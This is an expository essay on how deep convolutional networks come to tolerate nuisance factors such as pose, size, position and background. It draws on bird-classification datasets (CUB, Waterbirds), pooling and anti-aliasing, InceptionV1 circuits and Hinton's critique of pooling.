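# Abstract class representations and nuisance factors in deep convolutional networks

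## The argument and the networks it is about

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns a photograph into a label by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the numbers used in that arithmetic. Such a network can identify a bird's species, which requires giving the same label to photographs that look very different. One explanation is that the network represents a species abstractly, in a form that has no particular size, pose or position. If so, the abstraction might also explain why people find it hard to tell what a trained network has learned.

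The blue jay is a crested North American bird with a blue back, a pale breast and a dark band round its neck. One photograph might show a jay perched on a feeder and filling the frame, and another might show a jay flying against the sky, a few dozen pixels across. The bird looks mostly blue from behind and mostly pale grey from the front, but the correct label is "blue jay" in all these cases.

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels with three numbers for each pixel, the intensities of red, green and blue, so a picture of 500 by 500 pixels is a list of 750,000 numbers. The most direct way to compare two pictures is to subtract one list from the other, square the differences and add them. By that measure, photographs of a jay from the front and from behind may well differ more than photographs of a jay and another bird in the same pose on the same branch, because the branch,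 the sky and much of the outline cancel out in the second pair.

A row of six pixels shows how squared pixel differences can give more weight to an object's position than to a change in the object itself. In the row 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, the 9 is a bright spot. Moving the spot one place to the right produces a total squared difference of 81 + 81 = 162. Dimming it to 5 without moving it produces a total of 16, about a tenth as much.

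LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field called *Deep Learning*, made the same point with dogs. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like breed, can differ greatly in their pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position on similar backgrounds can be nearly alike. They concluded that a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold, could not possibly separate the dog from the wolf on raw pixels while keeping the two dogs together. This is a fair claim about photographs the classifier has not seen before, which are the ones that matter, but it is too strong if taken literally, because with 750,000 numbers per picture some weighted sum will sort almost any handful of photographs correctly. In their account, the task requires a representation that responds to the small differences between classes but not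 to the large differences in pose, lighting and background.

### How a convolutional classifier works

The basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a filter three pixels wide and one pixel high might have the weights −1, 0 and +1. On an evenly bright patch of 200, 200, 200 it gives 0. On a patch of 10, 10, 200, where dark meets light, it gives 190. This filter responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right, which might occur where a jay's dark neck band meets its pale throat. The network applies the same weights at every position because a pattern could appear anywhere in the image. The results form a grid called a feature map, with one number for each position.

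Each number then passes through a non-linear function, usually the rectified linear unit, f(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Pooling then shrinks the map, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

Filtering, rectifying and pooling make up a stage, and the output of one stage is the input of the next. A filter in the second stage computes its weighted sum over feature maps instead of raw colours, so it can respond to an arrangement of edges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, deep networks have from five to several hundred layers between input and output. In the textbook picture, which only roughly describes any real network, early layers detect edges, and later layers detect motifs, then parts of objects, then whole objects.

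A unit is one element of a layer, and its activation is the value it takes for a given image. In a convolutional layer, a unit has one activation for each position in the image. A feature is the property of the input that a unit, or a combination of many units, responds to. Late layers are the ones near the output.

The last step turns late-layer activations into a score for each class. If the activations are h₁, h₂, and so on up to hₙ, the score for "blue jay" is

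s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

usually with a constant added. The list of weights w₁ to wₙ is the class vector for the blue jay, and every other species has a class vector of its own. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. For one photograph of a Samoyed, LeCun and colleagues show scores of 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf.

The weights are not useful before training. In training, the network scores a small batch of labelled photographs, and an error function measures how far these scores are from the correct ones. Backpropagation then calculates how much the error would change if each weight in every layer increased slightly, and the training program moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many batches until the average error stops falling. The network is then judged on photographs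 that were not used in training.

The only information the network gets about jays during training is that large and small ones, seen from the front or the back, carry the same label. The training data doesn't specify what a crest is or that the distance to the camera doesn't matter.

Many leading vision models are now transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute each patch's representation using all the others. Abstraction is still worth studying in convolutional networks, partly because their design explicitly accounts for one kind of irrelevant change, a change in an object's position. These networks apply the same filter across the whole image, and pooling blurs exact location, so claims about position can be checked against a known mechanism. The philosophical discussion also developed around these networks. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner bases his account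 of abstraction on convolution and pooling in particular.

### A standard set of birds

Birds suit the question well because different species can look much alike, while birds of the same species can look very different. The usual collection is CUB-200-2011, which Wah, Branson and colleagues described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 60 for most of them. The team found the pictures through Flickr image searches and paid online workers to filter out the bad ones. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue describes the species as mostly North American and lists 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing.

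Wah and colleagues chose birds partly because they are hard to classify. Some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. Images of a single species also vary in lighting and background, and they vary enormously in pose, with birds flying, swimming, or perching half hidden behind branches.

The set's annotations make it especially useful for testing whether a network's activations still carry information about pose. Every photograph has a box round the bird and the pixel locations of 15 body parts, with a note of which parts are visible. Five workers marked the parts in each image, and the team took the median of their clicks. Each image also has 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part; 15 are for belly colour alone. The box shows the bird's size and position in the frame, and the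 part locations show a good deal about its pose, without any reference to the species.

Early results suggest how much of the difficulty came from pose and position. In 2011 the team's own baseline, which had to find the bird and its parts before classifying it, named the right species for 10.3% of test images, where guessing would give 0.5%. A simple classifier given the true part locations reached 17.3%. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) applied convolutional networks to the same task in *Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional Nets* and reached 75.7%, or 85.4% with the true boxes and part locations. Although these figures no longer show what classifiers can do, the gap of nearly ten points between the last two is still informative, because the birds were the same and only the information about part locations had improved.

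The method behind those figures also shows that much of the variation in pose can be removed before an image reaches the network. Branson and colleagues first ran a separate detector to locate the parts of the bird. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled regions of the photograph so that the parts lined up with those in a reference picture, and fed the aligned regions to the network. The best combination of features used lower layers for the aligned regions and higher layers for the unaligned image. That fits the idea that higher layers depend less on alignment, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns which features help a classifier, not how any unit responds as a bird turns.

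Their network was pretrained, as is typical. It had first learned to sort 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a much larger and more general collection, into 1,000 classes. The researchers then replaced its final layer with one that had 200 outputs, one for each bird species, and trained the whole network further. The features it uses to recognize a bird species may therefore have been learned from photographs of dogs, cars and furniture. Caltech, which hosts the bird dataset, warns that some of the dataset's images also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test images.

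### The argument in four premises

Call anything that changes the image but not the correct label a nuisance factor, and say that a response is tolerant to such a factor when it changes little as the factor varies, compared with the differences between classes. The argument then runs:

1. The correct label stays the same across nuisance variation. A blue jay is a blue jay near or far, perched or flying.
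2. A trained classifier succeeds by becoming tolerant to that variation.
3. So whatever represents the class inside the network has no particular size, pose or position.
4. People inspect a network's features by means of pictures, and a picture of a bird must show it at some size, in some pose and at some place in the frame.

Therefore the features are hard to inspect: any picture of them has to add details that the features themselves lack.

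Buckner comes close to this when he says that the network's representation of a category should not be read as depicting a single coherent example, though he does not set out these steps.

The label stays the same because people set up the task that way. The claim about tolerance concerns what happens inside the network, and a good score does not establish it. According to the connectionism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deep networks have enough capacity to memorize the right answer for every item in a large collection, even when the labels are assigned at random. Networks that do this fail on anything new. Perfect accuracy on the training photographs is therefore no evidence of tolerance. Correct answers on new photographs, in poses and sizes that vary freely, are better evidence, but only about the final answer. A network could in principle have one unit for jays seen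 from the front, another for jays seen from behind and a third for jays in flight, and add the three together in the class score. The score would be tolerant to pose even though each unit responded to only one pose, and a picture of what activates any of these units would look like a jay.

This possibility also casts doubt on the inference that the network has a class representation with no size or pose. That inference assumes that a single thing in the network represents the class, and it matters a lot whether that thing is one unit, the class vector or the whole range of activations that jays produce.

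One popular way to inspect a unit is to have a program construct an image that activates it as strongly as possible. The images grow more complex and object-like in higher layers, but without further processing many of them look "chimerical and nonsensical", in the words of the same encyclopedia entry. The argument would lead us to expect odd pictures like these, but they can't show on their own that abstraction is the cause. That further processing helps suggests that part of the problem lies in how the program constructs the image. A unit that responds to several unrelated things would also give a confusing picture, even if it tolerated little change in size or pose.

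The idea that a network "brackets" size or pose, or sets it aside, is also ambiguous. It may mean that the network has lost the information, as a black-and-white print has lost the bird's colour. Or it may mean that the network still has the information but doesn't use it to choose a label, as a person sorting colour prints by shape ignores the colour.

The formula for the class score shows how a score can ignore an object's size while the layer still encodes it. For example, a late layer might have only two units and a class vector for the blue jay of (2, 0). If a large jay produces the activations (5, 1) and a small jay produces (5, 4), both get a score of 10, but the second unit's activation still differs between them. If both photographs had produced (5, 1), the difference in size could not be recovered from that layer. In general, two images get the same score for a class whenever the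 difference between their activations is perpendicular to the class vector. In a layer of 2,048 units, a common width, 200 class vectors leave at least 1,848 independent directions along which the activations can vary without changing any score.

A network can give the same answer for near and distant jays whether or not its late layers retain information about distance. If they have lost it, a picture of the class has to show a size that those layers do not represent. If they have kept it, the late layers still represent each jay with a size and perhaps a pose. The class then lacks a single size only because its members have many, and someone inspecting the network could hope to read those sizes out.

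## What counts as a nuisance factor

The premise that a label stays the same across nuisance variation is of little use unless we know which factors are nuisances. Informally, a nuisance factor is anything that changes the image but not the correct label. This definition works well for an object's position in the frame, but it is harder to apply to a bird's size or the water behind a duck.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give a statistical definition. A variable n is a nuisance for a task if it affects the image x but carries no information about the label y:

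I(n; y) = 0.

Here I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show jays and half show sparrows. If both birds appear on the left of the frame equally often, learning the position leaves the odds at 50:50, and the mutual information is 0. If every jay is on the left and every sparrow is on the right, the position determines the label, and the mutual information is one bit. So whether position is a nuisance in this sense depends on the collection of photographs as well as the task.

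### Invariance, equivariance and tolerance

Write g·x for the image that results from applying a transformation g to the image x, such as a shift of ten pixels to the right. Write f(x) for the network's response, which may be one unit's activation or the activations of a whole layer. The response is invariant to a set of transformations if

f(g·x) = f(x)

for every image x and every g in the set. It is equivariant if

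f(g·x) = g′·f(x),

where g′ is a matching transformation of the response. The standard example is a feature map, which shifts when the image shifts. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing. An invariant response gives no clue to how far the image has moved, but an equivariant one often does.

Achille and Soatto also define invariance statistically. A representation z is invariant to a nuisance n if it contains no information about n, or I(z; n) = 0. This definition also covers factors that cannot be described as transformations of the image. Because it may be impossible to meet this standard and still keep the information about the label, they add a weaker one. A representation is "maximally insensitive" to n if it has as little information about n as possible while keeping all of the image's information about the label.

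Tolerance is a matter of degree, and a response may be tolerant over only part of a factor's range. Suppose a unit's activation for jays stays between 9 and 10 as the bird doubles in size, while other species produce about 2. The unit is tolerant to that doubling. If other species produced 9.5, the same small change would be enough to confuse them with jays. Buckner similarly calls a property invariant if it is perfectly conserved under a set of alterations, but describes the network's successive formats only as increasingly tolerant.

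The digits 6 and 9 show why the range matters. A 6 tilted by 10° is still a 6, but a 6 turned by 180° is a 9. If people tilt both digits equally often, by up to 20° either way, then tilt is a nuisance factor and it helps a classifier to tolerate tilts in that range. A classifier invariant to every rotation could not tell a 6 from a 9. Full invariance would do no harm in a program that only counts the digits on a page.

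### Size and the two woodpeckers

A factor that is a nuisance for one task may be the target of another. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes data as the product of many underlying factors, only some of which matter for any given task. For example, a program that estimates which way a bird is facing has to respond to direction but can ignore the species.

Size is a less obvious case. The downy and hairy woodpeckers are common North American birds, and eBird, an online database of bird sightings, describes their black-and-white plumage as nearly identical. But All About Birds, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online guide, gives a length of 14–17 cm for the downy (*Downy Woodpecker Identification*) and 18–26 cm for the hairy (*Hairy Woodpecker Identification*). These ranges don't overlap, so length alone would be enough to tell the birds apart.

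With a given lens, a bird's length in a photograph is proportional to its real length divided by its distance from the camera. A 16 cm downy woodpecker at 4 m and a 24 cm hairy woodpecker at 6 m therefore look equally large, since 16/400 = 24/600 = 0.04. Real size helps identify the species, while distance is a nuisance factor, provided that photographers tend to stand equally far from both species. Size in the image depends on both, so it is only weak evidence about the species.

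Birdwatchers have the same problem. *Tricky Bird ID*, Project FeederWatch's guide for people who count birds at feeders, calls size a reliable mark that is difficult to judge in the field. One participant drew lengths on a peanut feeder to compare the birds against. The guide also recommends comparing the bill's length with the distance from its base to the back of the head. A downy woodpecker's bill is about a third of that distance, while a hairy woodpecker's is about equal to it.

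The length of a bird's bill in pixels is equivariant to scaling, because it doubles when the picture doubles in size. The ratio of bill length to head length is invariant to scaling, because both lengths double and the factor of two cancels.

The ratio removes the effect of distance completely, but it is tolerant to a turn of the head only over a limited range. If we model the head as a ball, its apparent width stays the same as the bird turns from profile towards the camera, while the bill's apparent length shrinks with the cosine of the angle. A turn of 20° makes the bill look 6% shorter, which is small next to the threefold difference between the species. At about 70°, the hairy's bill looks a third as long as its head is wide, the same ratio as a downy in profile.

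### Camera, posture and plumage

Photographs of one bird species differ for at least three reasons. Viewing conditions may change the bird's position, scale or rotation in the frame. The bird may be perching, stretching or flying. The photographs may also show different individuals, which vary in sex, age and plumage.

Some changes in viewing conditions form a mathematical group. A set of transformations is a group if it includes doing nothing, applying any two in succession has the same effect as applying a single member of the set, and each can be undone by a member of the set. Shifts are an example. Moving an image ten pixels right and then five left is the same as moving it five right, and moving it five left again restores the original. This is only approximately true of real photographs, which lose pixels at the edge of the frame when shifted. Karianakis, Dong and Soatto (2015), in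 *An Empirical Evaluation of Current Convolutional Architectures' Ability to Manage Nuisance Location*, treat position, scale and aspect ratio as a group in this sense. They also list partial occlusion, where something hides part of the object, as a nuisance. An occlusion can't be undone from the image because the hidden pixels are missing.

The same difficulty arises when a bird turns around. Its rotations in space form a group, but no operation on the pixels of a front view will produce the back view, because the photograph does not show the back. Changes in posture are harder still, because a raised wing exposes feathers that were hidden, and these differ between species.

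Plumage does not fit the group description either. According to Project FeederWatch, males of both woodpecker species have a red patch on the back of the head, and juveniles may have a wash of red, orange or, rarely, yellow on the crown. All About Birds' *Downy Woodpecker Similar Species Comparison* adds that female downies lack the red and that birds along the Pacific coast are a dingy brownish grey below. No single operation g turns a male into a female for every species, so the equation f(g·x) = f(x) can't be written for sex. The statistical definition still applies. If photographs show males and females equally often in every species, sex is a nuisance for naming the species.

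Regional colour variation is more consistent across the two species. All About Birds describes hairy woodpeckers in the Pacific Northwest as looking coffee-stained and notes that downy woodpeckers follow the same regional patterns. Such a shared pattern might in principle allow factorization, in which class and a nuisance factor vary along separate, roughly perpendicular directions in activation space.

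Under the statistical definition, posture is not strictly a nuisance factor, even though changing a bird's posture does not change its species. Woodpeckers cling upright to trunks and ducks swim, so posture carries some information about species in almost any realistic collection of photographs, and I(n; y) is greater than zero.

### Background

The same problem is more serious for background. A duck on a lawn is still a duck, so the background does not affect the correct label. But most photographs of ducks show water, so the background predicts the label well and is not a nuisance factor by the statistical definition.

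Achille and Soatto partly anticipate this. One reason they give for wanting invariance is that a classifier might otherwise overfit to spurious correlations between nuisances and labels in the training set. That reason applies to correlations that arise by chance in a limited sample, but not to the one between ducks and water, which occur together in the world as well as in the sample.

The informal definition is about whether the correct label would change if only the background changed, while the statistical one is about how often backgrounds and labels occur together. The informal definition is more useful for testing a network because it leads directly to an experiment. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), for instance, uses pairs of images that share the object's pixels, position and scale and differ only in the background.

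A classifier can be right to use the background. According to eBird, the downy woodpecker often feeds on smaller branches than the hairy does. An expert would use that information when the bird is distant or blurred, and a classifier that did the same would make fewer errors on typical photographs.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that separates birds from their usual backgrounds by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto pictures of other places. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds showed oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds showed bamboo or broadleaf forest.

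In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class appeared on the matching background. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed waterbirds on land. In the test set, half the birds of each class appeared on water and half on land, so background carried no information about the label and was a nuisance even by the statistical definition.

We can estimate from these figures how strongly the background and label are correlated in training. If 56 images are 5% of the waterbirds, the training set has about 1,100 waterbirds, or 23% of its images. The label then has an entropy of about 0.78 bits, and the background gives about 0.54 bits of information about it. Classifying every image with a water background as a waterbird, and every other image as a landbird, would be correct for 95% of the training images.

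Achille and Soatto prove that any image can be expressed as a function of its label and a variable independent of the label. For Waterbirds, part of that variable could be whether the background is typical of the class. The background is typical for 95% of both waterbirds and landbirds, so typicality is independent of the label, and the two together determine whether the background is water or land. The theorem therefore guarantees that a nuisance exists, but the nuisance may not be a factor people would naturally name.

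Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. Ordinary training gave 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) identifies waterbirds on land as the combination on which ordinary training fails. The average stays high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each combination by its share of the training set, where waterbirds on land made up about 1%. With the same weighting, the rule that uses only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst combination.

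The network had therefore learned a good deal about the birds themselves, but its answers also depended on the background. Background may not explain every error on waterbirds on land, since a network trained on three times as many landbirds as waterbirds might also favor "landbird" when the evidence is unclear. The network had classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. After one pass through the training set, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to those of the background rule.

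Group distributionally robust optimization concentrates training on whichever combination currently has the highest error. With settings tuned for each method, this raised accuracy on the worst combination from 63.7% to 91.4%. Showing the network all four combinations equally often raised it to 88.0%. Both methods require someone to record the background of every training image. The robust method lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%, plausibly because the network relied less on a clue that was usually right.

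These results limit the argument's second premise, that a trained classifier succeeds by becoming tolerant to nuisance variation. Ordinary training rewards tolerance to a factor when responding to it causes errors on the training images. If the factor usually predicts the correct class, training can reward the network for responding to it.

Later work on Waterbirds suggests that the mix of backgrounds is only part of the explanation. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background after training on random subsets of the data, and 63.7% when the random subsets had more mismatched backgrounds. Choosing difficult examples while keeping that mix brought accuracy back down to 52.2%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods did notably worse on the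 worst combination after a moderate change in which species made up the rarest group. A good score on Waterbirds may therefore not show general tolerance to background.

### Background reliance in larger datasets

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with an unusually strong correlation, so it can't show how much networks depend on background in ordinary photographs. Karianakis and colleagues examined this on ImageNet with two early convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG16, counting an error when the correct class was not among the network's five highest scores. Cropping each image tightly to the object raised AlexNet's error slightly, from 20.0% on the whole image to 20.4%, although the crop removed all uncertainty about position and much of the clutter. Keeping a margin of about 25% around the object lowered the error to 15.1%. VGG16's error was 13.2% on the whole image, 12.4% on the tight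 crop and 8.4% on the crop with a margin. The useful context seems to lie close to the object, and including more distant surroundings seems to increase error overall.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) separated ImageNet objects from their backgrounds and tested 35 models on both, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Placing the objects on plain or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points, though some of that loss may occur because pasted objects look odd. Tests on the backgrounds alone give stronger evidence that models use background information. Six representative models, two of them convolutional, named the missing object correctly for 13.3% of backgrounds on average, whereas guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

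They then pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes and ranked the pairings by how different the two classes were. Two classes counted as similar if their class vectors, taken from ten trained classifiers, pointed in similar directions. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairings to the most different, and it fell for all 35 models. With some backgrounds, however, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. These were more often scenes of human surroundings than of nature.

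Dependence on background also varies with the size of the object. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted the objects back at several sizes, either on their own background or on a random one. A ResNet-50 that scored 76.1% on the unaltered photographs gave these results for objects in the centre:

| Object's share of the image | Own background | Random background |
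|---|---:|---:|
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% |

For the largest objects, accuracy on a random background was about 70% of accuracy on the object's own background, and for the smallest it was less than a quarter. The true effect of background could be larger, because the team pasted rectangular boxes that included a little of each object's original surroundings. Researchers therefore can't treat scale and background as independent nuisances. A network might recognize a distant jay against its usual trees but fail on an equally distant jay against an unfamiliar scene. If nobody had varied the background, that failure would look like poor tolerance to size.

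Some newer models depend less on background, at least on Waterbirds. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) found that three vision transformers did not seem to pick up the correlation between bird and background at all, but did not explain why. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested a more extreme version in which every training bird appeared on the matching background, so nothing in the training set could separate "waterbird" from "bird in front of water". Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, still stayed above 90% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background after additional pre-training designed to make them insensitive to background. They could not have learned this from the labelled birds, so it must have come from the earlier training.

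## How convolutional networks come to tolerate nuisance variation, and where they fail

A convolutional network's architecture mainly helps it tolerate changes in position. The network has to learn most of its tolerance to rotation, scale and viewpoint from the training images, so how much it learns depends on what those images show.

### Convolution and pooling

Convolution is equivariant to shifts, except near the borders of the image, so a feature map still shows where a jay's neck band is.

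Pooling discards some of this information. Suppose a layer keeps the largest value in each window of four. Then a row of eight responses,

[0, 0, 9, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0],

pools to [9, 0]. If the image shifts so that the 9 moves one place to the right, the 9 stays in the first window and the result is still [9, 0]. A shift of two places moves it into the second window and gives [0, 9]. The pooled map tolerates small shifts, but how small depends on where in the window the response began. Taking the maximum over the whole row gives 9 in all three cases. That value is invariant to position.

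Deep networks repeat this step. Five rounds of pooling that each halve the map reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, with neighbouring cells 32 input pixels apart. Tolerance to position then depends on how the network uses this grid. VGG-16 passes it to layers with a separate weight for every feature at every position, so a crest in the upper left and a crest in the centre are unrelated inputs.

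Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, measured how much this design reduces performance when images are shifted. They took a pretrained VGG-16, fitted new final layers for 160 ImageNet classes, and shifted the test images by up to 50 pixels. The baseline had about 32,768 adjustable weights per class, consistent with 512 features at 64 positions. One modified version used global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, followed by a single layer of class vectors, so it had only 512 weights per class, one for each feature. The average relative loss of performance under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.05, so removing the position-specific weights helped but did not make the network invariant.

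Alabau-Bosque and colleagues trace the remaining loss to the pooling steps that come before the average. Two neighbouring responses are enough to show the problem:

- [0, 0, 9, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0] pools to [9, 0], with a mean of 4.5.
- After a shift of one place, [0, 0, 0, 9 | 7, 0, 0, 0] pools to [9, 7], with a mean of 8.
- After a shift of four places, [0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 9, 7] pools to [0, 9], and the mean is 4.5 again.

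The larger shift is exactly one window, so it realigns the pattern with the pooling grid and leaves the mean unchanged, while the smaller shift changes it. The modified VGG-16's remaining sensitivity was periodic in the same way.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) reported that small shifts or rescalings of an image can drastically change a network's prediction. They attributed this to architectures that ignore the classical sampling theorem. Under this theorem, samples represent a signal faithfully only if they are close enough together to capture its finest detail. If a layer keeps every fourth value of a map that varies too quickly for that spacing, the result depends on which values it keeps.

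In 2019 Zhang proposed anti-aliased pooling as a remedy. The layer takes the maximum in a window starting at every position, averages neighbouring maxima, and only then keeps the averages at regular intervals and discards the rest. In the example with 9 and 7, averaging the maxima four at a time gives a pooled total of 10.75 wherever the pattern falls, as long as it stays away from the borders, whereas ordinary pooling gives either 9 or 16. But Azulay and Weiss found that anti-aliasing is a partial solution at best. One likely reason is that the rectifiers in later layers introduce new abrupt changes after the smoothing.

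### What training adds

Convolution does not help with rotation in the same way. The edge filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 gives 190 on a vertical edge. If the photograph is rotated by 90°, the same filter gives 0, because the three pixels beneath it are now equally bright. The network needs other filters to detect edges at other orientations.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found families of curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each unit in a family responds to the same curve at a different angle, and together the units cover the full circle. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one unit, its activation gradually faded and the unit for the next orientation began to respond. Each unit tolerates only a small rotation, but a later unit that summed the activations of the whole family could tolerate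 any rotation.

InceptionV1 has learned something similar for dogs' heads, which may face left or right in a photograph without any change in the breed. Over three layers the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Units in a later layer then respond to both. A simplified version, with L and R for the evidence in the two pathways, is

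L′ = max(0, L − R), R′ = max(0, R − L), head = L′ + R′.

A head facing left might give L = 8 and R = 0, so the head unit's activation is 8. A head facing right would give L = 0 and R = 8, and the same activation. A jumble of eyes, fur and snout that activated both pathways equally would give 8 − 8 = 0 in each, and the head unit would not respond. Mutual inhibition therefore makes the head unit's response depend on how the parts are arranged but not on which way the head faces.

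The real circuit is more complicated than this, since Olah and colleagues mention that parts of a head also affect the later units by more direct routes that bypass both pathways. They also had not yet tested their account by editing the weights. But the circuit is good evidence that a tolerant unit can get its tolerance from earlier units that each respond to one pose, which was only a theoretical possibility for jays in the discussion of the argument's second premise.

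InceptionV1 developed a pathway for each direction during training, presumably because ImageNet contains many dogs facing each way. Its architecture does not specify these pathways. Where a collection lacks such variety, researchers can add some through data augmentation. A program makes altered copies of the training photographs, for example by mirroring, cropping, shifting or tilting them, and gives each copy the original label.

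Augmentation can make a network fairly tolerant of rotation in the image plane. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) reports results for a ResNet-50 trained with rotated copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network scored 94.9% on upright test images and 90.1% on randomly rotated ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 74.1%. A vision transformer trained the same way lost less accuracy on CIFAR-10, falling from 96.3% to 93.7%.

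The same study tested an alternative in which another model turns each image upright before a ResNet-50 classifies it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.5% for upright images and 95.6% for rotated ones. Branson and colleagues similarly aligned the parts of a bird before classifying it.

Augmentation also has limits that adding more transformed copies would not overcome. Someone has to know in advance which transformations are nuisances and be able to apply them to the pixels. For example, a program can tilt a photograph of a jay but can't show the bird's other side. Azulay and Weiss add that networks trained with augmentation learn to be invariant only for images very similar to typical training images. A network might therefore tolerate a shift in an ordinary photograph of a jay but not in an unusual photograph of the same bird.

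### Whether tolerance carries over to other classes

Rotation has much the same effect on a picture of a jay as on a picture of a sparrow. If a network learned to tolerate rotation in general, a class with few examples would benefit from the rotated examples of other classes. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They made the class sizes very unequal, ranging from 4,828 training examples to 5. In one version of the data they rotated every image at random, and in the others they varied the background brightness or stroke thickness.

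They then applied fresh transformations to test images and compared the probabilities P that the network assigned to the classes before and after. Their measure was the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence,

E[Σ P(y|x) log (P(y|x) / P(y|x′))],

where x is the original image, x′ is the transformed one, and the sum runs over the classes y. It is zero if the transformation never changes the probabilities. If there were only two classes and rotating a character changed their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence for that image would be 0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1 log 0.25, or about 0.23.

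For all three transformations, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Showing small classes more often in the later part of training helped but didn't remove the difference, because repeating the same five rotated characters adds no new angles. Zhou and colleagues also made datasets in which every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of transformed versions varied. The trend remained, so it must come largely from how many transformations were in the training data for each class. They had more success when they trained a second network to imitate the transformations in the whole dataset, without class labels, and used it to generate new variations of the rare characters. This made the classifier more invariant on small classes, but they applied it only to brightness and stroke thickness because they knew of no such network that had learned rotation.

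These are small images of characters, and the networks had no earlier training on photographs, so the result may not hold to the same degree for birds. It is still relevant to them because the CUB collection has only about 30 training photographs per species, and few of those are likely to show a bird in any one unusual posture. A network that had learned what a flying gull looks like from many photographs might still fail to recognize a flying sparrow if all the sparrows in its training photographs were perched.

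### Hinton's objection to pooling

Geoffrey Hinton argued that pooling discards information about position that recognition requires. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) reported that he called it a disaster that pooling worked so well. A later collection of his answers, *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), includes his reasoning that when pooling windows do not overlap, the network loses the positional information it needs to detect precise relationships between the parts of an object.

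Suppose a network had one feature map for eyes and another for bills and kept only the maximum of each. It would produce the same two values for a jay's head and for a picture with the bill above the eye. The network would be invariant to the position of each part, but it would also lose the information about their arrangement that distinguishes a head from the same parts rearranged.

Hinton wanted to replace ordinary layers with groups of units called capsules. According to insideHPC's *What is Wrong with Convolutional Neural Nets?* (2017), each capsule outputs one value for whether something is present and a set of values for its pose. If a bird turned, the pose values would change but the presence value would not. The scheme is attractive, Hinton explains in *How to force unsupervised neural networks to discover the right representation*, because the spatial relationship between a part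 and the whole does not change with the viewpoint, so a network could learn it once and apply it to any view. At the time of the online session, he said he had not got capsules to work to his own satisfaction.

Hinton himself conceded part of the reply to his objection, which is that overlapping windows can preserve position. Suppose three windows of four cover places 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8. A response of 9 then produces one of four patterns:

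| Place of the response | Pooled values |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | [9, 0, 0] |
| 3 or 4 | [9, 9, 0] |
| 5 or 6 | [0, 9, 9] |
| 7 or 8 | [0, 0, 9] |

Together, the values locate the response to within two places, although each window is four places wide. Hinton called this coarse coding. He accepted that with enough overlap it would preserve positions accurately, but he no longer thought it was the best way to represent pose.

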